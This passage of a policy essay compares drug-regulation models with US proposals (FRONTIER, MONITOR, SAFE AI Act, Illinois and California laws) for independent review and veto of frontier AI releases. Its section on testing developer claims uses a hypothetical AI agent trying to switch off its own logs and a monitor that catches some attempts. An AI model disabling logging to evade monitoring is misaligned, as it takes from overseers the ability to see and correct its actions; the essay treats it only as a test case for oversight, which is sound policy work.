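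The EMA still refuses medicines, and companies that ignored its advice had a success rate of only 30 percent. Its experience suggests that a reviewer can help a developer and still credibly refuse approval, but that the people who helped should preferably not make the final decision. For AI, one team would advise Anthropic or OpenAI on its safeguards during development, and another would decide whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

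### Proposals for AI

As of 5 December 2026, the United States had no law requiring a frontier model to pass a review before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, according to Obernolte's office (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before a House committee. Trahan has since written a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is still a discussion draft. The current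 Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which The Next Web described in October after Politico published it. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Some states have already passed laws on outside review, described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

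| Proposal or law | Who examines the model or developer | Standard | Who can stop a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed private organisation that the developer chooses | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for government approval | The government, by withholding approval | No release |
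| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Commerce Secretary | Probably release, if the model meets the standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a government licence | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Release |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The law's own requirements, including a published safety framework | Nobody, through the audit | Release |
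| California SB 813 | A state-designated organisation, if a company hires one | The organisation's documented methods | Nobody | Release |

MONITOR is the only proposal that clearly reverses the default. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which rests on informal requests because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. If release required a licence, an evaluator who still had doubts on launch day would no longer have to persuade the developer to wait. But the strength of the veto would depend on what the government required for approval and whether it could extend its deadlines.

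The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER bill is closer to the FDA's system for clinical trials, because both let a developer proceed unless the government intervenes. But the FDA gets 30 days with the evidence before a trial starts, whereas the bill lets a developer publish its risk assessments on the day it releases the model. The licensed examiner, called an independent verification organisation, must report at least every six months but does not have to report before each launch.

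The standard is also generous. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer's protections are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage would pass easily, because the expected damage is $1 billion. A similar rule can work for a clinical trial, where the people who bear the risk can decline it, but people harmed by a cyberattack have not agreed to the risk.

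To suspend a model under a FRONTIER order, the Commerce Secretary would need to find that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. The model could return after 90 days because nobody had produced new evidence that it was dangerous, whereas a clinical hold keeps a trial stopped until the FDA is satisfied.

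FRONTIER has some intermediate steps. A developer that broke the rules on verification could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But those rules would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but notes that a company could spend more than $10 billion on research, have no revenue and be exempt.

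*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the bill would cover roughly five companies. Their verification organisations would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has no such requirement for smaller developers, and the Secretary would not have to act on a warning.

SAFE AI comes closest to the pyramid. It would combine binding standards, civil penalties, liability for harm that models cause to third parties, and emergency orders to halt a model. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that thalidomide exposed. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Until the rest took effect, the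 government would have its most severe sanction but few of the milder ones.

Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the bill, said in a 2026 press release that it would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden several state laws, including the Illinois law. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

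The state laws create reviewers but give them little power. A bad audit in Illinois could embarrass a company or lead to a penalty, but the auditor can't delay a launch. California will designate qualified verification organisations by 2028 but won't require anyone to use them. Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which up to five such organisations will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Most evaluators of frontier models have no such standards to apply.

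In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, more than a dozen groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Congress to go further, with independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any power for those auditors to stop a release.

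### Testing what a developer claims

Apollo Research has proposed that evaluators test the safety claims a developer makes about its own system, instead of judging whether the system is safe in general.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95 percent of an AI agent's attempts to switch off its own logs. The evaluator stages 200 such attempts, and the monitor catches 170. If the claim were true, the monitor would catch at least 190 on average, and would very rarely catch as few as 170 by chance. The evaluator can therefore reject the claim without predicting whether the model will cause a catastrophe. If the developer has said in advance that the release depends on this claim, rejecting it is a verdict to stop.

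This also makes repairs easier to judge. The developer can improve the monitor, and the evaluator can stage 200 new attempts against it. The developer could instead lower its claim to 80 percent, but then it would have to explain why 80 percent is enough.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses the claims. It can promise something easy, or leave out the danger that matters most. A true claim about monitoring doesn't show whether someone could steal the model. A law could reduce this problem by listing the subjects the claims must cover, much as the FDA tells companies what an application must contain.

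Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluator examined, so a new version would need another review. They also think evaluators should not decide which risks justify government intervention. On that view, an evaluator would report that the monitor had failed its test, and a public authority would decide whether the developer had to wait. This division would protect evaluators from the charge of making policy, but they would have no more power than they do now if the authority ignored their reports.

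Charnock and colleagues propose a way to pass such reports upward. An embedded evaluator would first take a concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body, and then to the government if the concern was still not dealt with. These steps resemble the pyramid, but they escalate only information, so someone at the top would still need the power to act on it.

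### The case against a veto

A developer has a reason to tell a reviewer less if what it says could block a launch. Charnock and colleagues note that developers already worry that embedded evaluators might find something that creates legal trouble. If a review is purely advisory, an engineer can admit a doubt without putting the release at risk.

Aviation suggests that regulators can protect candour without giving up their powers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that people in aviation who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline for it. In the United States, NASA collects many of these reports, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps the power to ground aircraft. A similar arrangement for AI could protect developers who report a fault early and punish those who hide one. The July FRONTIER bill would require the largest developers to give their examiners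 unredacted records. But it dropped the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, so an employee who volunteered information missing from the records could still lose their job.

A veto might make developers more guarded, but they have not been fully candid in advisory reviews either. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from its report on AI research, and Apollo found its access at OpenAI too limited for a credible assessment. A veto would also let a reviewer treat a missing record as a reason to wait, as the FDA can.

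Delay is a more serious drawback. Patients wait for medicines while regulators review them, and a company defending itself against hackers may need the newest model. A 30-day review would be longer than the 13 days OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic announced Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, so the delays would add up if every version needed its own review. Reviews could overlap with development, though, and minor updates might not need a full one.

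A strict deadline limits the delay but can damage the review. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If Carpenter is right, reviewers who are short of time tend to approve. The clinical hold partly addresses this, because a reviewer who finds a serious gap on day 29 can suspend the deadline by stating what is missing.

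A regulator's ability to meet any deadline depends on its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed pre-release check would be only as binding as the capacity of CAISI, the government's testing centre, allows. King says that the predecessor of the FRONTIER bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, FRONTIER itself provides no money for its new regulator.

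King would instead rely on private organisations that compete for work and attract engineers from AI companies and insurers. He expects competition to reward good work, because the government could take away a biased examiner's licence. But he also says that no developer wants an examiner known for being slow, and a developer might not want a thorough one either. Plants in the Gujarat experiment also chose their own auditors, who reported less truthfully than auditors assigned by someone else. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessment seems the better choice for a veto, provided the government pays enough to hire people who understand the models.

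A government could also abuse the power to refuse. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed the restriction in 2013, finding that it was political and had no scientific justification. Even an experienced regulator can therefore be overruled for political reasons, and the courts may take more than a year to reverse the decision, during which an AI developer might lose its market.

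This danger exists even without a new veto power, because the government already used an export law to stop Fable 5, reportedly without explaining the threat. Under the July version of FRONTIER, an order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Congress would receive a copy, and the developer could appeal to a court. Federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order, although they could still cite some other reason to restrict it by other means.

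The hardest objection to answer is that the tests are too immature to justify a ban. METR could not reliably measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results could almost never prove a model either dangerous or safe, so a regulator's decision would depend almost entirely on which of the two had to be proved. King therefore warns against writing today's technical standards into law, since they may soon be irrelevant.

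Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem, because nobody knows at the first trial whether a new drug is safe. The FDA lets a few people take a low dose under close observation, then allows larger trials as the evidence improves. A regulator could similarly approve a frontier model for a small group of monitored customers and require better evidence before a general release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models in stages, so the method is practical.

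The comparison with trials fails in two ways. Most of a trial's risk falls on its participants, while a single user of a model could attack thousands of strangers. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. While tests are immature, a veto is therefore easiest to justify when a release would be irreversible, because a mistaken delay can be corrected later.
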